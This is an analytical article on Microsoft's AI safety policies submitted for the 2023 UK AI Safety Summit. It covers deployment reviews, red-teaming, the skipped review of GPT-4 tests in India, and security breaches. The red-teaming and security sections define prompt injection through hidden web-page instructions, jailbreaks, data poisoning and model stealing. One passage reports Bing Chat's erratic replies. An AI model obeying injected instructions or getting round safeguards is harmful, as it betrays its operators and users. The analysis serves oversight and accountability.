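# Microsoft's AI safety policies submitted for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit

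## What the UK government asked for before the summit

*Microsoft's AI Safety Policies: An update prepared for the UK AI Safety Summit* is a 24-page document that Microsoft published on 27 October 2023. It describes how the company tests, secures and releases AI systems, under nine headings that the British government had chosen. Five other companies published answers to the same request that day, and a seventh followed within the week. The government wanted the answers published before the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

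The summit's subject was "frontier AI". The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, defined this as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. Because the definition sets no size or test score, a model stops qualifying as better ones arrive. In autumn 2023 the best-known example was GPT-4, the OpenAI model that also powered Microsoft's Bing Chat. The government chose two risks for the meeting, misuse (such as a model helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack) and loss of control (where an advanced system stops acting in line with human intentions). It left bias, misinformation and job losses mostly to other forums, and kept the meeting to about 100 participants.

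### The request and its dates

Formal preparations with governments and AI companies began on 4 September, according to the UK Parliament statement *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). Ministers set five objectives for the summit, and the third concerned the measures individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, wrote to the leading companies that month and asked them to set out their safety policies.

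Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) refers to "questions in your letter", so Donelan's letter included questions as well as a list of titles. The response mentions seven areas where the other companies mentioned nine, but it covers all nine. Anthropic noted in *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) that it had already given the government the same responses in a letter dated 5 October.

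On 27 October the government announced the companies' answers in a press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The same day it published its own guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which sets out what a safety policy might contain under each of the nine headings.

The order of these events matters when comparing the companies' answers with the guidance. Anthropic wrote its answers at least three weeks before the guidance came out, and the other five companies published theirs on the same day as the guidance. A week after the summit, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a statement by ministers to the UK Parliament, described the companies as having responded to the guidance by publishing their policies. The dates don't really fit that description, because the companies were answering a letter. The government consulted companies while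 it drafted the guidance, so they may have had some idea of what was coming, but nothing in the published record shows that they had seen the final list when they wrote.

The press release lists six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The government's web page of links to the companies' answers, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety: companies AI safety policies* (UK Government, 2023), has the same date but also lists a seventh, Inflection, a start-up that was building a personal AI assistant. Inflection's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) is dated 30 October, three days after the press release, so the government must have added it to the page later. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who posts as So8res (2023), called Inflection a late addition and left it out of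 his review for that reason.

### The nine areas and the 42 practices

The guidance has one chapter for each area, and each chapter breaks down into numbered practices. There are 42 in all.

| Area | In plain words | Link to the July 2023 White House commitments | Practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Deciding in advance which levels of risk will trigger which safeguards, including a pause | None given | 7 |
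| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Measuring what a model can do, and attacking it as an adversary would to find its failures | Yes | 4 |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Telling governments, users and the public about a model and its risks | Yes | 3 |
| Security controls, including securing model weights | Protecting AI systems from thieves and disloyal insiders, above all the learned numbers that make up a trained model | Yes | 8 |
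| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Giving outsiders a way to report flaws they find | Yes | 3 |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Marking a model's output so that people can tell where it came from | Yes | 3 |
| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | Studying the dangers and building defences against them | Yes | 4 |
| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Noticing and stopping people who use a model to do harm | Added by the UK | 6 |
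| Data input controls and audits | Checking training data for material that could make a model more dangerous | Added by the UK | 4 |

The White House voluntary commitments in the third column are non-binding safety pledges that Microsoft and other AI companies made in July 2023. The UK Government tied six of its nine areas to them. On those six, a company could report progress on a pledge it had made three months earlier. The government suggested two more areas, misuse and training data, because it thought risk management would probably need measures beyond those the companies had already promised. The remaining area, capability scaling, comes first in the list, and the guidance did not tie it to a White House pledge. The government's press release called it a new framework that several companies were already putting into action.

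The headings with the most practices do not necessarily involve the most work. Security has the most, with eight, but many are things any large technology firm would expect to do anyway, such as vetting suppliers, screening staff, training people to respond to incidents and keeping a register of risks. The security chapter draws on existing advice from Britain's cyber security and protective security agencies. Reporting has only three practices, but one of them is among the most demanding in the document. Before training a frontier model, a company would tell the government what data and computing power it planned to use and explain why the training run did not pose an unacceptable risk. It would then send updates during training and publish details at release.

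The practices also vary in length. In the evaluation chapter, a single practice on independent outside testers contains eight recommendations. Companies should give these testers enough time, let them fine-tune the model (train it further) to see what others could turn it into, and give them a version without the safety measures. The practice on watermarks, which are hidden or visible marks in AI-generated content, takes up one paragraph, and the government conceded in the same chapter that every existing technique could be bypassed. In the misuse chapter, the government recommended that companies filter the model's inputs and outputs, restrict users who repeatedly trigger the filters, and prepare to withdraw a model quickly in the worst case.

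### A menu, with no duty to order from it

The guidance was not binding. The government called it a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies at the cutting edge, and wrote that nobody should read it as "government policy that must be enacted". It recommended no particular combination of practices. It warned that some practices might turn out to be technically infeasible or even undesirable, and that the list surely left out good ones. A company that skipped a practice could therefore, in principle, have had a good reason.

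But the government also meant the guidance to help people reading the companies' policies "better understand what good policy might look like". Readers were likely to check the policies against its list of 42 good ideas, and outside reviewers were using the list as a marking scheme within days. The text supports both uses. A low score against the guidance shows that a company left things out of its answer, but it can't show that the company broke a promise or wasn't doing those things in practice.

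The request itself also drew criticism from Soares, who thought most of the nine areas were reasonable to ask about but found some glaring gaps, chiefly the lack of independent risk assessment. He proposed a panel of actuaries, separate from the companies, to estimate how much danger each company was creating and help decide whether it should be allowed to continue. The guidance partly addresses this by including outside evaluators and external verification, but it leaves each company to let the evaluators in and then make its own decision. Soares also doubted how much anyone could learn from written answers, since what counts is how the companies behave.

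### Microsoft's position

The government addressed its guidance to "frontier AI organisations", which it defined as organisations developing frontier AI. Microsoft only partly fitted that definition, because the frontier models in its products in 2023 came from OpenAI, its partner since 2019. OpenAI developed the models on supercomputers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft sold access to them through the Azure OpenAI Service and built them into its own products, such as Bing Chat.

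Microsoft asked in its introduction that its answer and OpenAI's "be read together". The request makes sense because much of what the government wanted to know concerns training, and OpenAI did the training. Microsoft's document has no account of how GPT-4 did when experts tested whether it could help with chemical or nuclear weapons, or whether it could copy itself and gather resources. That account is in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023). When a practice is missing from Microsoft's answer, readers have to check OpenAI's to find out whether it is OpenAI's job or missing altogether. On capability scaling, OpenAI's answer described a policy that the company had not finished writing.

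Microsoft had to answer for itself in other areas. OpenAI wrote that it did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models outside the company except to Microsoft. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so Microsoft's security mattered as much as OpenAI's. Microsoft also decided what went into its own products and which customers could use the models through Azure. The two companies shared a Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed frontier models before release.

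### The form of the submission

Microsoft's submission follows the government's nine headings in order, with a short introduction and conclusion. The chapter on evaluations and red-teaming is the longest, at four pages. Capability scaling, for which the guidance lists seven practices, gets two pages. Most of the 77 footnotes link to Microsoft's own blog posts, product documentation and policies. Microsoft is describing its own existing programmes, and an outsider could check little of the submission without going to other sources.

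Microsoft used the terms "map, measure, manage, and govern" throughout its submission. They come from the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body. As Microsoft used them, *mapping* means finding out what could go wrong, for instance by red-teaming. *Measuring* means working out how often it goes wrong and how well the safeguards work. *Managing* means putting the safeguards in place, and *governing* covers the policies, committees and senior people who oversee the rest. The terms are a sensible way to describe continuous work on a product. They are less suited to the central question of capability scaling, which is what a company would have to see before it stopped, because a firm could do all four conscientiously for years without writing down an answer.

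The submission also covers promises Microsoft had made in July. In *Progress with our AI commitments*, a blog post published the same day, Microsoft presented the submission as an update on those promises, arranged under the UK's headings. Each of the nine chapters opens with the commitments it relates to, separating the White House pledges from the ones Microsoft had made on its own.

Microsoft's own list, *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation*, has 14 items. Microsoft (2023) promised to adopt the NIST framework and confirm this to customers in its contracts, to publish a yearly transparency report, and to have people outside the product team red-team its high-risk systems before release. Three of the 14 are promises to support policies that governments might introduce, which Microsoft could do without changing how it built anything. These policies are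 licensing the most capable models, requiring AI providers to know who their customers are (as banks must), and keeping a public register of high-risk systems.

The July list also distinguishes Microsoft's work from OpenAI's more clearly than the submission does. For OpenAI models sold through Azure, Microsoft promised only to refer customers to any red-teaming results OpenAI made available. For its own highly capable models, it promised to have a written safety plan before training began and to have independent outside experts test the models, including for dangerous capabilities, before release. At the time, these stricter promises applied to models that Microsoft "may train itself in the future".

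## What Microsoft said on capability scaling and red-teaming

The main safeguard for the OpenAI models Microsoft was selling in 2023 was a release process the two companies ran together. Microsoft described it in about half a page, under the heading of responsible capability scaling.

### From finished model to finished product

A review begins when a model reaches a capability threshold that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on. Staff at the two companies then prepare written evidence of how they looked for, measured and addressed risks, and they include adversarial tests and outside evaluations "as appropriate". They draw on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rulebook for AI products, and on OpenAI's experience of releasing models.

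The file goes to the joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which reviews the model before its first release or its use in another product. The board's work includes "capability discovery", or finding out what the model can do. Microsoft wrote that the board's processes dated to 2021 and that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through them.

Microsoft then carries out a second review, without OpenAI, of the product rather than the bare model. A model behaves differently once engineers have added filters, given it standing instructions and connected it to a search engine. These changes reduce some risks and create others, so the reviewers check whether the safeguards work in the product that customers will use.

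Microsoft did not name the DSB's members or explain what happens when the two companies disagree. It also did not say whether the board could block a release, or whether either company could go ahead without it.

Microsoft described its internal hierarchy in more detail. A Responsible AI Council, co-chaired by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, brings senior leaders together with research, engineering and policy staff to settle hard cases. Below the council, each product group has designated staff who work on responsible AI with a vice president and a central Office of Responsible AI.

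Microsoft also repeated its support for licensing highly capable models and wanted governments to coordinate licensing internationally. Licence holders would give regulators information that they could act on quickly. The requirements would have applied to Microsoft's competitors as well as Microsoft, and they depended on governments that had not yet agreed to such a system.

### Against the seven scaling practices

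Microsoft's chapter covers the guidance's seven scaling practices unevenly.

| Practice in the guidance | What Microsoft offered |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before development and before deployment, then keep monitoring | Reviews before release, of the model and then of the product; nothing before training |
| Set risk thresholds in advance | Thresholds agreed with OpenAI, but no published definition or example |
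| Commit to specific safeguards at each threshold | None; crossing a threshold leads to a review |
| Fit safeguards to each stage of development and deployment | Partial: extra safeguards at the product stage |
| Prepare to pause if safeguards are missing when a model reaches a threshold | None |
| Share risk assessments and safeguards with governments and other companies | A joint process with OpenAI, and support for future licensing |
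| Set up internal accountability and external verification | A detailed internal structure, but no outside check on the scaling process |

Microsoft had thresholds but published no test or score for them, so nobody outside the two companies could tell whether they were strict or very loose. The UK Government wanted companies to define their thresholds through specific, testable observations, so that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also suggested setting a lower threshold as a buffer, since a model might pass the dangerous level between two tests.

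Microsoft's thresholds had a different function from those in the government's guidance. In the government's example, a company wants to avoid releasing a model that would significantly increase the risk of cyberattacks. The company would decide beforehand what result would show that a model had become that dangerous, and which safeguards it would then need before continuing. After adding the safeguards, it would reassess the remaining risk. It would notify the government when the model crossed the threshold and again before deployment. In Microsoft's process, crossing a threshold meant that a board would review the model, but Microsoft did not specify what the board would do next.

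Leaving the decision open has some merit, because a board can respond to findings that no rule anticipated. The government conceded that the science of evaluation was too immature for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk reliably, and it wanted companies to consider unexpected findings and expert forecasts too. But a board that meets when the model is finished and the launch is being planned is under commercial pressure to approve it. Committing in advance is meant to settle part of the decision before that pressure arrives, and to let outsiders see later whether the company kept its commitment.

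Microsoft came closest to addressing pauses when it said that lessons from testing feed into policies "for defining off-limits technology development". It did not say what was off limits. Pausing a training run was arguably OpenAI's responsibility, but the government's practice also covered cutting access to models already in use. The government suggested warning customers that this could happen and planning for the disruption. Businesses that had built on GPT-4 through Azure were Microsoft's customers, so it was up to Microsoft to address that part of the practice.

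For development, Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's Risk-Informed Development Policy (RDP), which another version of the submission calls the "Responsible Development Policy" (Microsoft, 2023). That policy was unfinished, so in October 2023 neither company had published a final rule about when to stop training. The gap matters because the government considered some models dangerous merely to possess, since a thief could take one before any release, and the DSB's review came too late to address that danger.

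### Red-teaming the model and the application

Microsoft reported much more on testing. It set up its AI Red Team in 2018. Red-teaming began as a security exercise, but Microsoft had widened it to cover failures that don't involve an attacker, such as a chatbot giving harmful content in response to an innocent question.

The submission has three examples of what a tester might look for in a language model:

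- *prompt injection*, where text from a user or a third party makes the system do something its operator did not intend (a web page with hidden instructions, say, that a chatbot reads while searching);
- *content harms*, where ordinary or malicious use produces harmful material;
- *privacy harms*, where the model gives out personal information about someone, whether or not the information is correct.

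Microsoft's testers examine both the base model and the application built on it. They test the base model to learn what it can do and how someone might misuse it, which helps the company decide what the model is suitable for. They then test the application for failures that persist despite the safeguards. Testing only the application could miss a weakness that a filter hides, and the weakness would return when another customer used the same model without the filter. A fault in how a product handles web pages, meanwhile, may not appear in tests of the base model alone.

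The testers also repeat their tests, because a generative model can answer the same prompt differently each time and one harmless reply is weak evidence that a prompt is safe. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful answer once in every 50 tries, on average. A tester who tries it once has a 2% chance of seeing the problem, while one who tries it 100 times has about an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. If users then send a million prompts like it, they will get around 20,000 harmful answers. Microsoft therefore ran several rounds of testing within each operation, and more after release as the product changed.

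It is harder to tell how much of this was already standard practice. Microsoft described its red-teaming process as work under way, writing that it was "implementing processes" to make sure its AI Red Team, which is independent of the product groups, tested every generative AI product the company rated high-risk. It had already updated its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of engineering rules for all Microsoft products, to include AI-specific threats in the guidance on anticipating attacks.

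Microsoft's promise of outside testing, carried over from July, was even narrower because it covered only models that the company might train itself. The submission added that Microsoft was building the capacity to organise these tests, which would cover biosecurity and cybersecurity.

In its four practices on evaluation and red-teaming, the UK Government wanted developers to test for deception and for a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, and to start before training by studying smaller or earlier models. Microsoft reported no results of that sort. The government also wanted companies that deploy a model to evaluate it in the setting where people will use it, and to keep doing so after release. Microsoft's answer on this point is specific and fairly convincing, as one would expect from a company that mainly turned someone else's model into products.

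### Measuring failures

Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible. Microsoft used metrics to find out how common a failure is and whether a safeguard reduces it. The metric it explained most fully is *groundedness*, which measures how closely an answer follows a source the user supplied. The evaluator breaks the answer into claims and checks each against the source. A claim the source does not support counts as ungrounded, even if it is true.

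A shop might give a chatbot its returns policy, which allows returns within 30 days. If the chatbot tells a customer that the limit is 30 days and that the shop opens at nine, the opening time is ungrounded because it isn't in the policy, even if it is right. If the policy is out of date and the real limit is 14 days, the chatbot's "30 days" is wrong but still grounded. The metric helps catch a model that makes things up when it should be summarising, but it doesn't measure whether the source is correct.

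Microsoft listed two other general metrics, *relevance* (whether the answer addresses the question) and *similarity* (how close it comes to a model answer). All three metrics measure quality, so a model could score very well on them and still give excellent help to someone planning a cyberattack.

Microsoft relied on content filters to deal with unsafe output. These are separate AI models that check the user's prompt and the reply. Microsoft measured how well the filters worked, built them into the Azure OpenAI Service and sold a version that rates the severity of harmful text and images. It also turned this system on by default for Llama 2, a Meta model that Microsoft hosted.

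### Bing Chat as Microsoft's example

Microsoft used Bing Chat, the search chatbot it launched in February 2023, to illustrate the whole method. Before the limited preview, Microsoft and OpenAI staff red-teamed the underlying GPT-4 model, and a mixed team of experts then attacked the application over many rounds. Other testers behaved like ordinary users to see what could go wrong without an attacker. After release, testers from different regions and backgrounds kept trying to break the system, and Microsoft used their findings to improve it.

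Microsoft's engineers added metrics for harmful content, ungrounded content and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. They partly automated the measurements so they could rerun them whenever the product or its safeguards changed. To manage the risks, the company released the chatbot in stages, linked its answers to source websites, filtered its output and gave the model standing instructions about how to behave. It also limited the number of exchanges in a session, because the chatbot tended to drift in long conversations.

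Microsoft's account explains well how to improve a product, but it omits how badly the launch went. Microsoft introduced the limit on exchanges within two weeks of launch, after long conversations had turned strange. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* reports that the chatbot told one publication's staff it wanted to be human. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" replies before Microsoft put the early model into Bing. If that report is right, testing had found the problem and Microsoft launched anyway. Releasing in stages did limit the number of people affected, which is why the government recommended small, reversible releases.

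### GPT-4 in India

The more serious problem with the example is that in 2022, before the launch, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge or the DSB's approval. The board existed to review models before they reached users.

The fullest account is an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in The New Yorker in April 2026 and based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to Madhyamam Online's summary of their findings, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey gave an earlier account in a book. According to a summary of an extract, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, OpenAI's chief executive had not told his directors about the test.

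In February 2023, when journalists were asking about the chatbot's history, a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may well be true of 2020, but the statement didn't cover what Indian users were getting by late 2022. In 2024, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied to The New York Times that the tests had involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

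The test probably could not have done much harm. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in May 2026 that the model posed no great risk. She was a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Musk accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. GPT-4's later record supports her view, since it reached a vast number of people without a catastrophe. But a company learns whether a model is safe enough by reviewing it, so skipping the review because the model will probably be fine defeats the purpose, and the same habit could be disastrous with a more dangerous model.

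Microsoft wrote in October 2023 that it had "exercised" the review process on GPT-4, which can be literally true if the board reviewed the model at some point before its wide release. But Microsoft also said the process comes before a model's first release or deployment, and in India the review did not come before deployment. A reader in 2023 would have assumed that the board had seen GPT-4 before the public did.

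In another sign that the joint board's decisions did not reach the people who needed them, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. The director Helen Toner later found that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. This failure was OpenAI's, and it suggests that neither company treated the board as the firm checkpoint that Microsoft's text implies.

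### A second disputed review

In a video deposition for the same trial, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a later model to skip a safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Altman took the stand the following week and rejected testimony that depicted him as dishonest, calling himself an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

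Murati may not have meant the joint board. Harrison Dupré describes an "internal safety board", while AI Directory uses the name "deployment safety board" but presents it as OpenAI's own. The shared name makes it more likely that she meant the joint board.

Accounts also differ on whether the model was reviewed. According to AI Directory, Murati made sure it was. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, without a safety review. However, Piedmont Exedra reported that Molo put this to an expert witness as something he expected to prove, and that the expert answered on the assumption that it was true. If Murati was talking about the same model, the two accounts conflict. Her testimony is therefore good evidence that someone tried to bypass a review, but weak evidence that the model was not reviewed. It also concerns OpenAI's conduct, whereas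 it was Microsoft that decided to go ahead in India.

### The policies that came later

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which contained the advance commitments missing from the RDP in October. The framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, including cybersecurity and help with weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI committed to release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and to stop developing any model whose risk remained critical. A revision in April 2025 reduced the levels to two, high and critical, and allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

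Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025, following a pledge it and other companies made at the next AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The framework covers three kinds of ability: offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Microsoft first runs its most capable models through benchmark tests as an early warning. If the results are concerning, staff examine the model more deeply and rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical. Higher ratings require stronger security and further safeguards before deployment. Microsoft also committed to pausing development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce.

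Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published about 16 months after the submission, added the three things the submission most clearly lacked: published thresholds, safeguards tied to them and a promise to pause development. The thresholds are still described in words, and Microsoft's own staff decide whether a model meets them. Two careful observers could disagree about whether a model's help to a weapons-maker was "medium" or "high", and the British government had hoped to avoid that kind of disagreement.

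The public record doesn't show whether the DSB still meets. Its role would be smaller now anyway, because Microsoft no longer depends on OpenAI for all its large models. In August 2025, Microsoft began public testing of MAI-1-preview, a general-purpose language model it had trained itself. The DSB was set up to review OpenAI's models jointly with OpenAI, so it is not well suited to reviewing a model like that. Microsoft's own framework and its 2023 promise of outside testing apply to the most capable of its own models.

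## What Microsoft said on security, reporting and the remaining areas

Microsoft devoted two pages of its submission to how it protected AI systems, and most of the measures it described also protected the rest of its cloud. OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models with Microsoft, so a thief could steal them from either company. Reviewing a model before release does little good if someone has already stolen it.

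### General security, extended to AI

Microsoft based its answer on its Security Development Lifecycle. This requires *threat modelling*, in which engineers work out how someone could attack a product, choose defences and check that they work. Central engineering teams and the group under the chief information security officer monitor whether product teams comply.

AI systems are open to some attacks that an ordinary threat model would not cover. An attacker can plant bad examples in the training data (poisoning), query a model to extract private data it was trained on (model inversion), or collect enough of its outputs to build an imitation (model stealing). Microsoft had added guidance on AI threats to the lifecycle and trained staff to use it. It had also worked with MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, on a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

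Microsoft devoted one sentence to model weights. It said it encrypted them "where applicable", both at rest (in storage) and in transit (while moving between computers), and applied stricter controls to highly capable models. Such encryption protects against a thief who takes a disk or taps a cable, but much less against an intruder who logs in as an authorised user, because the system decrypts the data for that user.

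Microsoft adapted its sentence about encrypting weights from commitments it had made just over three months earlier. In July it wrote that weights "will be" encrypted, and in October it changed this to "are" and cited the July document in a footnote. The July promise is weak evidence that Microsoft kept it, and Microsoft did not say what the stricter controls were.

Microsoft was most precise about access to its datacentre buildings. Staff with an approved business need could enter for a limited time, under a policy of *least privilege*, or giving people no more access than their work requires. Microsoft logged the requests and looked for unusual patterns. It did not say whether the same rules applied to copying a model's weights, or how many people could copy them. For its AI environments, it claimed only "strong identity and access control" and monitoring for external and internal threats.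 Microsoft was a little more specific about insiders in the July document, where it promised to watch for unauthorised access, data leaving the company and changes to security settings.

| Practice in the guidance | What Microsoft offered | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cyber security, including suppliers | Development rules, simulated attacks, a supplier security programme | General, with AI threat modelling added |
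| Identify and protect AI assets | Encrypted weights, stricter controls for highly capable models | Yes |
| Keep developers and leaders informed about risks | Training in AI threat modelling | Yes, but nothing on senior leaders |
| Plan for incidents involving AI | Rapid response and containment, regular tests of plans | Mostly general |
| Monitor how systems behave | Security monitoring, checks for abuse of the Azure OpenAI Service | Both |
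| Help users to use AI securely | Documentation, content filters, a route for reporting flaws | Mostly |
| Manage physical, personnel and cyber risks together | Datacentre perimeters, time-limited entry | General |
| Reduce the risk from insiders | Monitoring, but nothing on staff screening | Mostly general |

Microsoft offered something under all eight headings, which it could not do for capability scaling, and outside reviewers praised the chapter. The general security measures are relevant too, since model weights are files and a spy can steal them by the same methods as any other file. But this also makes Microsoft's general security record evidence of how safe the weights were.

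### The 2023 email intrusion

A US government inquiry into a breach of Microsoft's cloud had been under way for eleven weeks when the company published its submission. The submission does not mention the breach, which involved cloud email, not model weights. The inquiry reported no theft of an AI model.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest account of the attack. The board, which brought together US officials and private experts to study major cyber incidents, found that a hacking group linked to the Chinese government had broken into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people in May and June 2023. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. In July, Microsoft sent warnings to 63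 high-profile people in the UK whom the hackers had targeted or compromised.

The hackers got in with a stolen signing key. When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a *token*, a digital pass signed with a secret key, and the mail system checks the signature before it opens the mailbox. Whoever holds the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts. This key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced such keys by hand, and stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process led to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

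The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw in Microsoft's software let tokens signed with the key open business and government mailboxes too. With both, the hackers could get into almost any Exchange Online account in the world.

State Department staff, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in. They used an alert they had written, which relied on logs that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had obtained the key, but it still didn't know the answer nine months later.

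Microsoft had told the public in a blog post on 6 September 2023 that the key had probably leaked through a *crash dump*, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. The company soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, and it admitted this to the board in November. It corrected the post in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board, so the post was still uncorrected when the British government received the submission.

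The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It reached this conclusion partly because other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Where possible, Google, for example, recorded the tokens it issued, which makes forged ones easier to spot, and automated the replacement of keys.

How relevant this breach is to the security of model weights depends on how separate Microsoft's AI systems were from the system that was breached. The stolen key belonged to a consumer login system that Microsoft had designed more than 20 years earlier. The computers holding GPT-4 may have had much better protection, but Microsoft didn't describe it in enough detail for anyone to tell. Hackers whom the US government has tied to Russian intelligence got closer to the company's own secrets in a second breach, which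 Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. They reached senior employees' email, some source code and internal systems.

On 2 November 2023, the last day of the summit and six days after the submission, Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme to improve security. Microsoft's *A new world of security* (2023) says the company had concluded "in recent months" that faster and more sophisticated attacks called for a new response. Microsoft had therefore probably reached this conclusion before it sent the British government an account of its "state-of-the-art" practices, but the account does not mention it.

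The board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors oversee the security work themselves and publish a plan with dates, and that the company consider putting off new features until security had improved. The British guidance had also suggested board-level responsibility for protective security, but Microsoft's security chapter did not mention its directors. In April 2024, Rob Joyce, a member of the review board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024) that he had seen "significant effort" at Microsoft to clear out old technical problems and strengthen basic security. That June, Brad Smith told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the board's report.

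### Flaws that outsiders find

Microsoft had a long-established process for handling security flaws that outsiders report, called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the Microsoft Security Response Center. If the centre confirms it, staff work with the researcher and the product team on a fix, then publish the details and credit the finder. Delaying publication gives users a chance to protect themselves before attackers learn about the flaw.

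The centre deals with the most serious flaws first. Microsoft had recently published a severity scale for AI systems, called the AI bug bar, with new categories for flaws that arise from the use of AI. It also rates its security updates as low, moderate, important or critical, so that customers know which to install first.

In October 2023 Microsoft opened a bounty programme that pays for some reports of AI flaws, starting with the AI features in Bing, with awards of up to $15,000. Its cloud programmes offered up to $100,000 and its platform programmes up to $250,000. The gap suggests that Microsoft valued reports of AI flaws less, but the comparison is rough. An expert can take months to find a flaw that compromises an operating system, while an amateur may find a new jailbreak in an afternoon.

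The UK Government also doubted that bounties would work as well for AI as for software. Engineers can usually fix the bugs they find in code, but it is often unclear how to fix a weakness in a model, and publishing one that nobody can fix may only help attackers. The government still wanted companies to accept reports of many kinds of failure, including bias, poor performance and models acting against their users' intentions. Microsoft's reporting process was developed for security, and the company did not say in its submission how many of these failures it covered. Microsoft was working on a separate process for sharing information about dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it had founded that July with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

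Cloud companies find flaws in their own systems as well as hearing about them from outsiders. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that the companies do not always publicly disclose the flaws they find themselves when customers have no patch to install. It recommended that they disclose all such flaws, and gave the one behind the email intrusion as an example.

### Labels, research, misuse and data

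Microsoft covered the other four areas more briefly. It had begun labelling images from Bing Image Creator using C2PA, an open standard it helped to write, which attaches a sealed record of an image's origin to the file. It had awarded research grants to 125 projects at 75 institutions, though these covered scientific and other beneficial uses of AI as well as safety. To detect misuse of the Azure OpenAI Service, it stored prompts and replies for up to 30 days, and approved customers could opt out. The government thought investigators of severe misuse might need logs going back several months. The chapter on data dealt largely with copyright and how Microsoft handled customers' data, and included a promise to pay if someone sued a business customer over a Copilot's output. The government had been concerned mainly about training data that could make a model more dangerous, such as information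 about making weapons, but readers had to look to OpenAI for policies on such data.

### What governments wanted to know

Microsoft tailored its reporting to different readers. Users got notices in the product's interface and an FAQ page. Developers building on the Azure OpenAI Service got a *Transparency Note*, which explained how the models worked, what they were suitable for and where they tended to fail. The note drew on OpenAI's *system card* for GPT-4, a report on the model's abilities, risks and tests. Microsoft provided a white paper on Bing Chat for regulators and others with broader questions.

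This is a reasonable way to explain a finished product, but the UK Government wanted companies to inform governments much earlier:

- *Before training*, besides its plans for data and computing power, a company would say where the computers were and who provided them, give evidence from smaller models and list the dangerous capabilities it expected.
- *During training*, it would report test results at each checkpoint and say whether any dangerous capability had come as a surprise.
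- *At release*, it would give the government full details and publish a version without anything that would help attackers.
- *After an incident or a near miss*, it would report what had happened, who was affected and how to avoid a repeat.

Microsoft's reporting chapter does not commit to giving governments any of this information. OpenAI was the obvious company to report on its own training runs, but Microsoft owned the supercomputers, so it knew where they were and could have confirmed how much computing power OpenAI was using. In July, Microsoft had argued that the law should require advance notice of large training runs, and had suggested reporting unusually heavy computer use to a regulator. It did not offer to start reporting before the law required it. In Microsoft's defence, the government admitted that the right authorities to receive such reports might not exist yet.

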